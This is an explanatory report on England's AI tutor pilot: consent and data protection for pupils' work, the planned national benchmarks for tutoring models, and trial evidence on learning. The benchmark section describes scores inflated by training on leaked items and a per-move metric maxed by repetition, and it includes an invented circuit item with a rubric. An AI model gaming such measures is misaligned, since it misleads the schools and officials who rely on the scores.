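| Train a model on a pupil's clicks and response times | Unclear, because these may not count as "work" |
| Use a pupil's conversations to test a new version of the tutor | Probably not, because testing is not training |
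| Count which questions pupils get wrong, to improve the product | Probably not |
| Give a pupil's record to another tutoring company | No, unless that company trains a model on her work |

The Product Safety Standards require companies to get permission before they use what pupils type to train AI models or to develop and improve products. The DfE bases this rule on copyright. A pupil owns the copyright in her essay, and if she is under 18, a parent or guardian has to give permission. Copyright doesn't cover a click on "2/7", so pupils have to rely on data protection law for much of what an AI tutor records.

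### What data protection law adds

UK data protection law requires an organisation to have a lawful basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. According to the DfE's standards, the regulator currently considers "legitimate interest" the likely basis for generative AI products used by children. This allows a company to use data without consent if it has a good reason, needs the data and does not override the child's interests.

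If an online service offered directly to children relies on consent, children aged 13 or over can give it themselves, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Nearly all pupils in Years 9 and 10 are at least 13, so the government's promise to ask parents before training AI on pupils' work goes further than the law requires.

The law also requires a company to explain its use of data in terms children can understand and to assess the risks before it starts any high-risk use. The Children's code, the regulator's rules for online services that children use, adds further protections. How much a company has to do depends on whether it is a "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, or a "processor", which follows the school's instructions. *A step towards clarity*, by Atabey, Hooper and colleagues, points out that a company's role depends on who actually makes these decisions, whatever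 the company calls itself.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited 28 edtech companies in 2024 and 2025 for its report *Edtech examined* (2026). Most considered themselves processors, but almost 70% were controllers for at least some of what they did, according to Leiu in *ICO spotlight on Edtech*. Most reused children's data for their own purposes, in several cases to train AI. More than 40% had never carried out a full risk assessment. One company's "anonymised" data could still be linked to individuals.

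One finding particularly relevant to AI tutors is that some companies used subcontractors whose terms allowed them to keep children's data for AI training. A tutor built on another company's model constantly sends pupils' messages to a subcontractor. A pioneer that hadn't read that subcontractor's contract closely could therefore break its promise to parents, even if it handled the data as promised itself.

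The audits were voluntary, and the ICO received no evidence that the failings had harmed children, according to Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*. Security was generally good, and companies accepted 98% of the recommendations. The ICO did not name the companies, so it is impossible to tell whether they included any of the pioneers. Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, complained in Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* that schools therefore can't tell which products broke the law.

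The findings will feed into a statutory code on children's data in educational technology, which the government plans to introduce through secondary legislation. For now, the promise on training leaves parents with practical questions. The April release does not cover whether a child can still use the tutor if her parents refuse permission, how long a company may keep her work after the pilot, or what happens if her parents agree and later change their minds. That last case is difficult because a company can't easily remove what a model has already learned from an essay, even after deleting the essay from its files.

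## The national benchmarks for AI tutors

The DfE and i.AI are building national tests for the AI models that power classroom tools. Models would have to meet a minimum standard before pupils try tools based on them. The work was at the discovery stage in July 2026, and no official test items, pass mark or results had appeared by early December. Similar tests by researchers can show that a model helps too much or misses a pupil's mistake, but so far they are a weak guide to how much pupils learn.

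### What i.AI and the DfE are building

On its page *AI Classroom Tutors*, i.AI calls the project the "Sovereign Benchmark" and describes the tests as the first national benchmarks for AI tutors. Teachers are helping to write example classroom interactions and criteria for scoring a model's replies. Some examples cover ordinary teaching and others cover safeguarding. In April the UK government said the benchmarks would check that AI tools are accurate, age-appropriate and safe, and would let officials assess new models quickly.

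i.AI warns that "at this stage" the benchmarks are not meant to show schools which tools are suitable. A head teacher choosing between two maths tutors would get no help from them. A pass would only mean that a model was good enough to try out.

Booth reported in *Randstad returns* that DSIT was using the recruitment agency Randstad to find hundreds of teachers for this work, under a two-month contract worth £900,000. That is as much as three of the pilot companies receive between them. Split among 300 teachers, it would come to £3,000 each before the agency's costs and fee. DSIT did not say how Randstad would choose the teachers or what experience they would need. Randstad had run the National Tutoring Programme until the government dropped the agency in 2022.

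The procurement record, DSIT's *Provision of Teacher Services* (2026), shows that the department published the award on 1 July, two weeks after it chose the pilot's suppliers. Testing in schools was due to start that summer, so pupils may have used some of the tools before there was a benchmark for the models to pass. It is unclear whether i.AI will test the models already in use.

### The £300,000 contract reported in August

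In August, Tes reported a £300,000 contract for standards on teachers' use of AI under the headline "school AI benchmarks". This is almost certainly a different project from the national benchmarks for AI tutors. It closely matches the plan in DfE's *Developing a Digital and Data Skills Pathway* (2026) for a framework of the skills school staff need, with "minimum and aspirational standards". The framework is meant to guide staff training and does not involve testing AI models.

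The sum and the timing fit too. Stotles' *Developing a Digital and Data Skills Pathway* reproduces the notice the DfE published in May before inviting bids. It values the contract at £300,000, though the DfE later set a budget of up to £500,000. Stotles now lists the contract as awarded but doesn't name the winner, so the match is not certain. The trade association techUK (2026) also treats the staff skills tender and i.AI's benchmarks as separate pieces of work.

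### From a classroom scenario to a pass mark

This invented example shows how a benchmark item could work. A Year 9 pupil is studying a series circuit with two identical bulbs on a single loop of wire. She writes that the second bulb will be dimmer because the first has used up some of the current. The current is the same all the way round, so the bulbs are equally bright. Her homework is due in ten minutes, and she asks the tutor to write the right answer for her.

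The testers send this scenario to a model and save its reply. Suppose one reply includes a sentence to copy: "The current is the same everywhere in a series circuit, so both bulbs are equally bright."

A second model produces this reply: "Current is a flow of charge, a bit like water going round a closed pipe. If the first bulb used some up, where would it go? What does that tell you about the current on each side of the bulb?"

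The scoring guide gives one point for each of four criteria:

| Criterion | Sentence to copy | Guiding questions |
|---|---|---|
| The science is correct | 1 | 1 |
| The reply tackles the idea that bulbs use up current | 0 | 1 |
| The pupil still has to do some of the thinking | 0 | 1 |
| A 13-year-old could understand the reply | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

A test of factual accuracy alone would rate the two replies equally.

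The second criterion is debatable, since a marker could argue that "the same everywhere" already corrects the pupil's idea. Testers therefore ask two people to mark the same replies separately and compare the results. Suppose they apply one criterion to 100 replies. Both award the point for 65 replies, both withhold it for 15 and they disagree on 20, split evenly. They agree 80% of the time, but each awards the point to 75% of replies, so they would often agree by luck:

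agreement expected by chance = (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 62.5%

A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much better the markers do than chance, as a share of the most they could improve on it:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A score of 1 would be perfect agreement, so 0.47 suggests that the criterion needs clearer wording or more examples.

Human marking is slow, so many researchers use a second AI model to mark the tutor's work. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of maths tutoring that uses images as well as text, the AI marker's scores had a correlation of 0.725 with those of human experts, which is usually read as accounting for about half of the variation in the experts' scores. Two different AI markers had a correlation of more than 0.98 with each other. AI markers can therefore agree closely with each other but differ from teachers, perhaps because they make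 the same mistakes. *Elmes* (2026) lists several known biases in AI markers, including a preference for longer answers and for a model's own writing.

Finally, the testers add up the points and compare the total with a pass mark. Setting the pass mark is a judgement about what is good enough. One way to set it is to ask teachers to pick out replies they would only just accept in their own classroom, then use the average score of those replies.

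### How an average can hide a dangerous answer

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items worth four points each, and the pass mark is 90%. One model averages 3.7 points on 995 items but scores zero on the other five, where it tells a pupil who mentions abuse to keep it secret. A second model averages 3.5 points on every kind of item and never gives a dangerous reply.

First model: (995 × 3.7 + 5 × 0) ÷ 4,000 ≈ 92%

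Second model: (1,000 × 3.5) ÷ 4,000 = 87.5%

If safeguarding and teaching items are combined into one score, a model that gives dangerous replies could pass by teaching well while a safer model fails. Officials can prevent this by scoring safeguarding items separately and failing any model that gives a dangerous reply, however well it teaches. i.AI plans to include safeguarding items but has not said how they will count towards the result.

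A model with a perfect safeguarding score may still sometimes give dangerous replies. If it gives one in 1% of cases, it has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set of that size (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Teachers couldn't write that many, but software could produce variations on their examples with slang, spelling mistakes or other languages.

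### Research benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Some published benchmarks test what a model knows about teaching. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) describes one, the Pedagogy Benchmark, which uses questions from a national exam for teachers in Chile. A model could do well on it and still give a pupil the answer to her homework.

Other benchmarks make the model teach. In *EducationQ* (2025), which uses 1,498 questions from existing tests, one AI model plays the teacher, a second the student, and a third evaluates their conversation. Developers can run this kind of test cheaply, but AI students are often unrealistic. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI tutors, reports that teachers found simulated students unnaturally attentive and their language and emotions unconvincing.

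The closest match to i.AI's plan is *TutorMoments* (2026), from the American AI research institute Ai2. In 462 transcripts of real maths tutoring, teachers marked moments when the tutor had to choose between giving more help and asking the pupil to think harder. When the teachers disagreed about what a moment called for, the majority view became the correct answer. In the test, a model takes over from the human tutor for five turns with a simulated pupil, and an AI marker judges whether it made the right choice.

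Edtech Insiders' newsletter *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* describes two more benchmarks. EduClaw-Bench follows simulated learners over 30 days, and ELBench tests general ability and safety as well as teaching.

| Benchmark | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| MMTutorBench | Include Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | Gemini scored 4.77 out of 6, GPT-5 4.41 |
| TutorMoments | Seven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Models tended to help too much; detailed instructions raised every model's scores |
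| EduClaw-Bench | Include GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen models | Almost none kept up strong tutoring for 30 days |
| ELBench | Seven general and two built for education | Neither education model led on the education tests |

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date. A model's scores on individual criteria can also matter more than its total. Gemini and GPT-5 have fairly close totals on MMTutorBench, but on a criterion called "scope" Gemini scored 0.71 out of 1 and GPT-5 only 0.38.

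The human tutors in the TutorMoments transcripts did no better than the models. They chose well in 46% of the moments that called for help and 18% of those that called for a harder question. This doesn't show that AI tutors are better, because the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have been improved. A benchmark built from difficult cases can make ordinary human teaching look poor, so any pass mark would be easier to interpret if i.AI also published experienced teachers' scores on the same items.

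### Whether high scores predict learning

Little evidence shows that higher scores on these tests lead to more learning, mainly because few researchers have checked. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 76 had some evidence on the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured what people learned. Just one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the studies were not designed to measure learning, so these figures do not mean that AI tutors failed.

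The best direct comparison is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). It measured how much adults improved on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for entry to postgraduate courses, after an hour with one of 13 AI tutors. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems the models had written. The experts strongly preferred some models to others, but several models with poor ratings produced gains similar to those from human tutors.

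This result weakens the case for relying on expert ratings, but it doesn't show that they are worthless. The study averaged fewer than 200 sessions per AI tutor, so it could easily have missed modest differences between them. In addition, the experts rated plans and problems, whereas the students spent most of their time in conversation.

Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed was part of the explanation. Students sent more messages to models that replied faster, and in the maths sessions, students who sent more messages did more correct practice and improved more. These are correlations, so speed may not be the cause. But a benchmark that scores only the text of a reply would give an answer the same mark whether it took two seconds or thirty, even though a 14-year-old might give up during the longer wait.

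A score becomes less reliable once developers train their models to raise it. *The learner who does not learn*, a paper from October 2026, examined a measure that, like many tutoring benchmarks, scores each teaching move separately and averages the results. The highest possible score came from repeating one activity five times. This would soon bore a pupil, but a marker who looks at one move at a time can't see the repetition. The paper recommends publishing the answer that would earn the top score, so that anyone can judge whether it is good teaching. i.AI could do this with little effort.

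*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) uses AI ratings to study and improve a tutor's behaviour but argues that developers must measure students' real performance to know whether the tutor works. The national benchmarks could sensibly be used in a similar way, to screen out poor models before trials with pupils. The trials would still be needed to show whether the remaining models help.

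### What a model's score leaves out

A DSIT spokesperson told Booth that the benchmarks would help make sure "these tools meet strict safety standards before they reach classrooms". i.AI describes a narrower test, of the technology that powers the tools. The same model can behave very differently in two products, because each company adds its own instructions, teaching materials and filters. In TutorMoments, changing the instructions alone raised every model's scores. A national test that used plain instructions could underrate a model that works well in a carefully designed tutor, while one that used detailed instructions could pass a model that a company then uses carelessly.

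Officials could avoid much of this problem by testing each finished product, but they would have to test many more systems. Edtech companies are unlikely to do this testing unprompted, since most don't run their products on the published research benchmarks, according to Edtech Insiders.

Short tests don't measure what happens after the tutor's first reply. The guiding questions about the circuit earned full marks, but the pupil might answer "I don't know, just tell me", and the tutor's second reply could give away the answer. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) addresses this by scoring each exchange twice, once for the chatbot's help and once for whether the student takes it up or ignores it. Over a school year, a tutor must also remember what the pupil found hard and return to it later. The EduClaw-Bench results suggest that many systems are weak at this, although the learners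 were simulated.

Leaked questions are a risk for any benchmark. If test items appear online, developers may train a model on them, deliberately or not, and its score will rise even if it teaches no better. StudentBench avoided this by having former exam writers produce new questions. i.AI wants its benchmarks to raise quality across the market, so companies will need to see what it is testing. It could publish some items for practice and keep the rest secret. Even the secret items reach a company's servers when officials test its model there, so i.AI would need the company to agree not to keep them or train on them. It would also need a supply of new items.

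Models also change quickly. Google's Gemini Flash went from version 3.5 in May 2026 to version 3.8 in September, and a pass for one version would be weak evidence that the next would pass. Officials could repeat a benchmark within days if an AI model did the marking, which is an advantage over a school trial. They would need to keep the same marker, or check a new one against teachers again, to be sure that a change in the score came from the tutor. They would also need to know when a supplier had switched models. The DfE already expects suppliers to repeat their safety tests after a switch, but it has not said whether suppliers must tell i.AI about it.

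## What trials of AI tutors have found

The DfE's Susan Acland-Hood told MPs that the government had seen "quite promising evidence" for good AI tutors and for AI that supports human tutors, Kenney reported. That description is fair for AI that helps human tutors, and for AI maths tutors when a teacher is closely involved, but too generous for pupils working alone, which is probably how many would use a tool for homework. In the largest school trials of 2026, most gains were small or absent, and many pupils hardly used the tutor. *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reported that experts called the evidence "in its infancy" when ministers announced the plan in January.

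### The trial closest to the pilot

Google and Eedi, now one of the pioneers, ran a seven-week trial of their own product in May and June 2025 and analysed the results themselves (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025). The trial involved 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10, the same year groups as the pilot, at five UK secondary schools that already used Eedi for an hour of maths a week.

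A pupil who got the first question in a short unit wrong received help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a pre-written hint about their likely mistake, and the other 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the software randomly chose whether a qualified teacher would write the messages or check drafts by LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. The teacher could approve, edit or replace each draft before the pupil saw it.

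| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on at least one try after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of learning because the pupil had just discussed the same question or a very similar one. The last row is better evidence because pupils had to answer a question on a new topic before getting any help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on this measure, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. Its lead over written hints was ten points and much more certain.

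The same pupils had both kinds of chat, so the trial can't show what happens to a pupil who uses AI for months. The tutors said they had picked up teaching ideas from the drafts. If they used those ideas when working alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage. All the questions came from Eedi's own platform, and no pupil took an outside exam. In its newsletter, Eedi called the trial "a small first study" and said it was not definitive proof that AI tutoring works.

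Eedi and Google DeepMind have since begun a larger trial with 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it was due to run for 12 weeks from April 2026 and end with a standardised test. No results had appeared by early December.

Eedi also advertises a two-year randomised trial in which its pupils finished 0.30 standard deviations ahead of others in maths. The company commissioned the trial, and the research firm WhatWorked Education analysed it. The trial began in 2023 with 2,901 Year 7 pupils in 20 schools and tested Eedi's platform as a whole. It is good evidence for the company's questions and teaching material, but not for a generative AI tutor.

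### What the human reviewers changed

The 17 tutors in the LearnLM trial sent 74.4% of the model's 3,617 draft messages unchanged. They changed only one or two characters in another 2%, usually to remove an emoji. When they later reviewed the drafts they had changed, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

That error rate is low, partly because the subject was maths, where the platform could give the model the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. But the tutors looked for errors only among drafts they had changed, so the rate excludes any mistakes they missed and approved. Even the recorded rate, about one error in 700 messages, would produce roughly 1,400 errors a day at the volume Medly AI reports.

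Most of the tutors' edits concerned teaching rather than facts. Of all the edits, 44% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to move on while the model was still asking them to explain it. Another fifth changed the tone or added a personal touch, such as recognising a pupil the tutor had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

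If each draft has a 74.4% chance of needing no change, a conversation with ten messages from the tutor has only about a 5% chance of needing none:

0.744¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The real figure is probably higher, because edits are likely to cluster in difficult conversations. Many of the edits were small, but without a reviewer, pupils would have received all 926 drafts that tutors changed, including about 410 that tutors thought were badly paced.

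The trial had no group that used LearnLM without a reviewer, so its results apply to the model and a qualified teacher working together. The pupils saw the same chat window whether or not the tutor was using AI, so some may have tried harder because they thought a person was reading their answers. A pupil using an AI tutor for homework would have no teacher reviewing it and would not have that reason to try harder.

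### Practice scores and exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025), a study in Türkiye, found that pupils can do much better in practice with AI and then worse in an exam. About 1,000 high school pupils had four 90-minute maths practice sessions over a term. One group used GPT-4 through an ordinary chatbot, a second used a version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers, and a third had no AI.

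Compared with pupils without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly, and those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

All three groups then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, equivalent to getting 50 marks instead of 60. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version largely avoided this harm, but they did no better than pupils without AI, despite their success in the practice sessions. A pioneer that reports only how many questions pupils answer correctly in its app could therefore show a large improvement even if those pupils have learned nothing extra.

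### Cognitive offloading

Bastani and colleagues attribute the result to pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch", a form of cognitive offloading. Offloading is harmful when a pupil hands over the step she is meant to be learning, such as finding a common denominator, because she gets the right answer without practising that step. Using a calculator in a physics lesson need not be harmful, because the pupil offloads the arithmetic but still has to choose the equation.

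Hamsa Bastani worries that people who rely on AI in this way won't build the basic skills they need to use it well later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Some researchers call the long-term version of this problem "cognitive debt", according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, though few studies have followed pupils long enough to test the idea.

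A Stanford University review from November, the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), includes several other studies of offloading ("K-12" is the American term for schooling up to 18). In one, as Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe it, Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million answers on an American maths platform. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on graph problems, which were harder to paste. On similar questions later answered under supervision, their odds of getting the text problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student with an 80% chance of being right would drop to 75%. This pattern is consistent with offloading, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI, so other changes may have contributed.

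In one study in the Stanford review, Kreijkes and colleagues asked 344 Year 10 pupils in England to study two passages using a chatbot, their own notes or both. Pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used the chatbot alone. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. This result suggests that pupils' opinions, though easy to collect in a pilot, are a poor measure of learning.

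The Education Endowment Foundation announced in *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* that it had set up a £2.5 million fund for research on how generative AI affects learning, including cognitive offloading.

### Whether a tutor should hold back answers

The DfE's safety standards require a tutoring tool to withhold full solutions by default and ask for an attempt first. The Turkish study supports this, but later research is less clear. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Walker and colleagues report that those who got the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The students given hints felt more independent, but they made more mental effort and submitted answers repeatedly.

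Two other trials with American university students found no significant benefit from making them try a task before getting AI help, or from offering help before they asked. In Belgium and Spain, 122 high school pupils did better with a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only the solution.

These results are compatible if the quality of an explanation matters more than when it appears. In Türkiye, the hint-giving tutor drew on teachers' guidance and the ordinary chatbot did not, so the benefit may have come partly from better hints. Adults who volunteer for a study may also read explanations more carefully than a 14-year-old with homework due, who might just copy the answer. The DfE's rule is a sensible precaution for the pilot's age group, but the evidence doesn't justify applying it to every pupil and task. The pioneers could compare different rules.

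### AI that assists a human tutor

Acland-Hood's second claim, about AI that supports human tutors, has better evidence. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested a tool that suggests what a tutor might say next during an online maths session. The pupil talks only to the tutor, who can ignore or change the suggestion. The two-month trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils at American schools that receive extra federal money because they serve many low-income families.

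Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. The gain was nine points for pupils of lower-rated tutors, according to the National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026). The tool cost about $20 a year per tutor.

Gains in mastering single topics can shrink in a broader exam. The researchers roughly estimated that a full year with Tutor CoPilot might raise end-of-year test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past about 1% of the others. They hadn't designed the trial to measure this, so the estimate is very uncertain. At $20 a tutor, even a small gain may be good value, but only for a school that already has tutors.

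AI tools that help teachers or tutors do not always help their pupils. In another Turkish trial, of 193 teachers, Sungu and colleagues gave some a general GPT-4o assistant for a term while the rest taught as usual. Teachers with the assistant used it mostly to produce teaching materials, which they revised little. Walker and colleagues report that average exam scores didn't change, but pupils became less motivated and less confident, and scores fell among pupils whose teachers had performed below average before the trial. Unlike Tutor CoPilot, which gave weaker tutors specific advice when they needed it, the Turkish assistant left weaker teachers to judge its output for themselves.

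The tools in the English pilot are mainly for pupils to use directly. A version of Tutor CoPilot would fit the evidence better, but schools would have to pay for human tutors, and most schools have cut back on tutoring since the National Tutoring Programme ended.

### The larger trials of 2026

The best evidence on ordinary classroom use comes from Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the American charity Khan Academy, in 18 schools for pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. The pupils used Khan Academy's maths exercises in existing daily catch-up sessions, and Khanmigo was set to coach them rather than give answers.

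Pupils offered the software gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which would move an average pupil past about 3% of the others. Those who took an active part all year gained an estimated 0.14 standard deviations. Other research has found similar gains for Khan Academy without AI, so the exercises may account for nearly all of the effect.

Another trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues isolated the effect of the AI tutor more clearly, because all 6,997 pupils practised on the same maths platform and only some had the tutor. Walker and colleagues report that pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. When pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, the tutor improved results on one question they had practised, but not overall.

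Google reported a much larger gain in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools, run with Fab AI and supported by the education ministry. Teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons, and pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set. Walker and colleagues, who give the number of pupils as 1,423, report that scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with normal teaching. Google has an interest in the result because it took part in the trial. The comparison also combines the effects of AI, computers, pair work and redesigned lessons. English schools already have some of these, so the gain from adding AI there could be smaller.

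*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Maryland in which students given an AI assistant became less engaged and got lower grades. The university had developed the assistant for its 40,000 students and asked the researcher Jing Liu to test it first. Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025, and 2,379 students took part. Undergraduates organise much of their own study, so the harm might be different in a supervised school lesson, though pupils doing homework also have to organise themselves.

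A new study from England compared AI with human maths tutors. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published on 1 December, reported that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, and the researchers called the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking".

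*研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua republished by 东方财富网, almost certainly describes the same study. Researchers at a college in England randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 to Khanmigo, a teacher or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The students did two 20-minute sets of hard maths problems, and 149 of them gave usable answers. AI seemed to help them keep trying, but did less than a teacher to help them master the problems or reduce their stress. A 40-minute trial is too short to predict the effect of a year's tutoring, but it is directly relevant to the government's case for AI as an alternative to private tutors.

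### How much pupils use the tutor

In the Tennessee trial, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once. But the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low found that most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Few pupils had the conversations about their reasoning that tutoring is meant to provide.

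*Access is Not Enough* by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) reports two randomised trials in which younger pupils used AI even less. The trials involved 355 American pupils in grades 1 to 5, aged about 6 to 11. One group used an AI reading tutor alone, and the other also had a human tutor to motivate them. Despite timetabled sessions, nearly half of the pupils working alone never used the AI tutor, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having a human tutor added only one to four minutes a week, and reading scores didn't improve.

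The sessions ran for 14 to 31 weeks, according to the National Student Support Accelerator. Even five minutes a week for 31 weeks comes to about two and a half hours, while the most successful human tutoring in the Education Endowment Foundation's evidence took 15 to 25 hours. Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), that the results didn't necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because pupils hadn't used it enough to find out. She is right that low use leaves the teaching untested, but it still matters to schools buying the software, which won't raise the grades of pupils who don't open it.

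Low use is an old problem in educational technology. In a study of 181,000 students on a maths platform, only 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week and 41% never logged on. According to *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57% of the variation in use. Use therefore depends a lot on whether adults build the tool into their teaching.

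An AI maths tutor called Goblins did better in Arizona, where teachers chose the problems and set them for particular pupils. Half of about 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, Barshay reports. Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the end-of-year test than similar pupils who used it less. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, called this about three extra months of learning, though the Education Endowment Foundation's conversion table would make it two. The study did not randomly assign pupils to use Goblins more, so the keenest pupils may have practised more. Only 6% of pupils used it for half an hour a week or more.

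Liu, who also led this study, suspects that pupils liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which could answer in several languages. English suppliers may not be able to offer this, because under the DfE's standards they should avoid characters that suggest a person. That rule may make it harder to get pupils to use the tools.

### Why the results differ

The Stanford researchers found that 52 of the 1,686 papers they had collected by the end of June 2026 had strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others were descriptive studies or reviews that were not designed to measure an effect. An AI model did the first round of screening for the 32 newest papers, and at least two researchers checked each paper the team discusses. The Khanmigo and Maryland results appeared after the cut-off.

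Forty-two of the 52 papers are about AI for students, and most of the new studies took place in universities. Only two of the 42, the LearnLM trial and the Year 10 reading study, tested pupils in the UK, with 509 pupils between them. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more promising when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use consistently improves learning.

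The main trials differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

| Trial | Age and subject | What adults did | How researchers measured learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, UK | 13–15, maths | Approved every AI message | Next question on Eedi | Probably better than human tutors alone |
| Bastani and colleagues, Türkiye | High school, maths | Supplied guidance for one version | Exam without AI | Ordinary chatbot harmful; hints made little difference |
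| Oreopoulos and Low, US | About 11–14, maths | Ran daily catch-up sessions | Maths test | Small gain, similar to practice without AI |
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | Junior secondary, maths | Planned and led the lessons | Maths test | Gain of 0.258 |
| Robinson and colleagues, US | About 6–11, reading | Motivated one of the groups | Reading achievement | No gain |
| University of Maryland, US | Undergraduates, several subjects | Added the tool to courses | Course grades | Lower grades |

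In the two trials with the most favourable results, a teacher either checked the AI's messages or led the lesson. Both trials also involved Google, and the LearnLM trial measured learning on the same platform that provided the help. Supervision is a plausible reason for their success, but these trials can't prove it.

The evidence is thinner outside maths. In English, two American studies of a reading and writing tool called Coursemojo found higher state test scores among about 4,800 pupils aged 11 or 12, but the researchers compared existing groups rather than assigning pupils at random. For languages, the closest trial is a German one in which 391 pupils wrote essays in English. Their revisions and later writing were about as good after feedback from GPT-4 as after feedback from teachers. This supports using AI to mark French writing, but the trial didn't test conversation or a full tutor.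 Science studies have become more common, but many are about computer science or university students.

Few trials have tested whether gains last. Some American studies found that students still remembered more after three days to a week, but a GCSE pupil needs to remember Year 10 material for a year or more.

The other Stanford review, *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, ranks types of tutoring by how much contact pupils have with a person. It rates human tutoring as highly effective, human tutoring with AI support as potentially just as good or better, and AI-only tutoring as of "unknown effectiveness". The National Student Support Accelerator, which produced the review, exists to promote human tutoring and defines "high-impact tutoring" as live and human-led, which excludes AI tutors. But its rating for AI-only tutoring is consistent with the trials, and it accepts that software may be useful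 for extra practice.

### Disadvantaged pupils

The government wants the tools mainly for disadvantaged pupils, the group for whom the evidence is weakest. In March the first edition of the Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), identified educational inequality as an important gap in the evidence. The November edition found little new evidence on it. There are no published results on how a generative AI tutor affects pupils eligible for free school meals in England.

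Researchers have more often compared stronger and weaker students, and their results conflict. Guided Learning in Sierra Leone helped pupils more if they were already better at maths. In a study of university students learning to program, unrestricted ChatGPT widened the gap between those with little prior knowledge and the others. In a Taiwanese study, 770 high school pupils learned programming with the same AI tutor. Choosing each pupil's next problem based on their behaviour, rather than following a fixed order, raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations, with beginners and pupils at lower-ranked schools gaining most.

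Pupils who don't understand a topic often don't know what to ask, so a tutor that picks the next task may help weaker pupils more than a chatbot that relies on them to ask good questions. But pupils from poor families don't all have low attainment, and one with high marks may need a quiet place to work more than easier problems.

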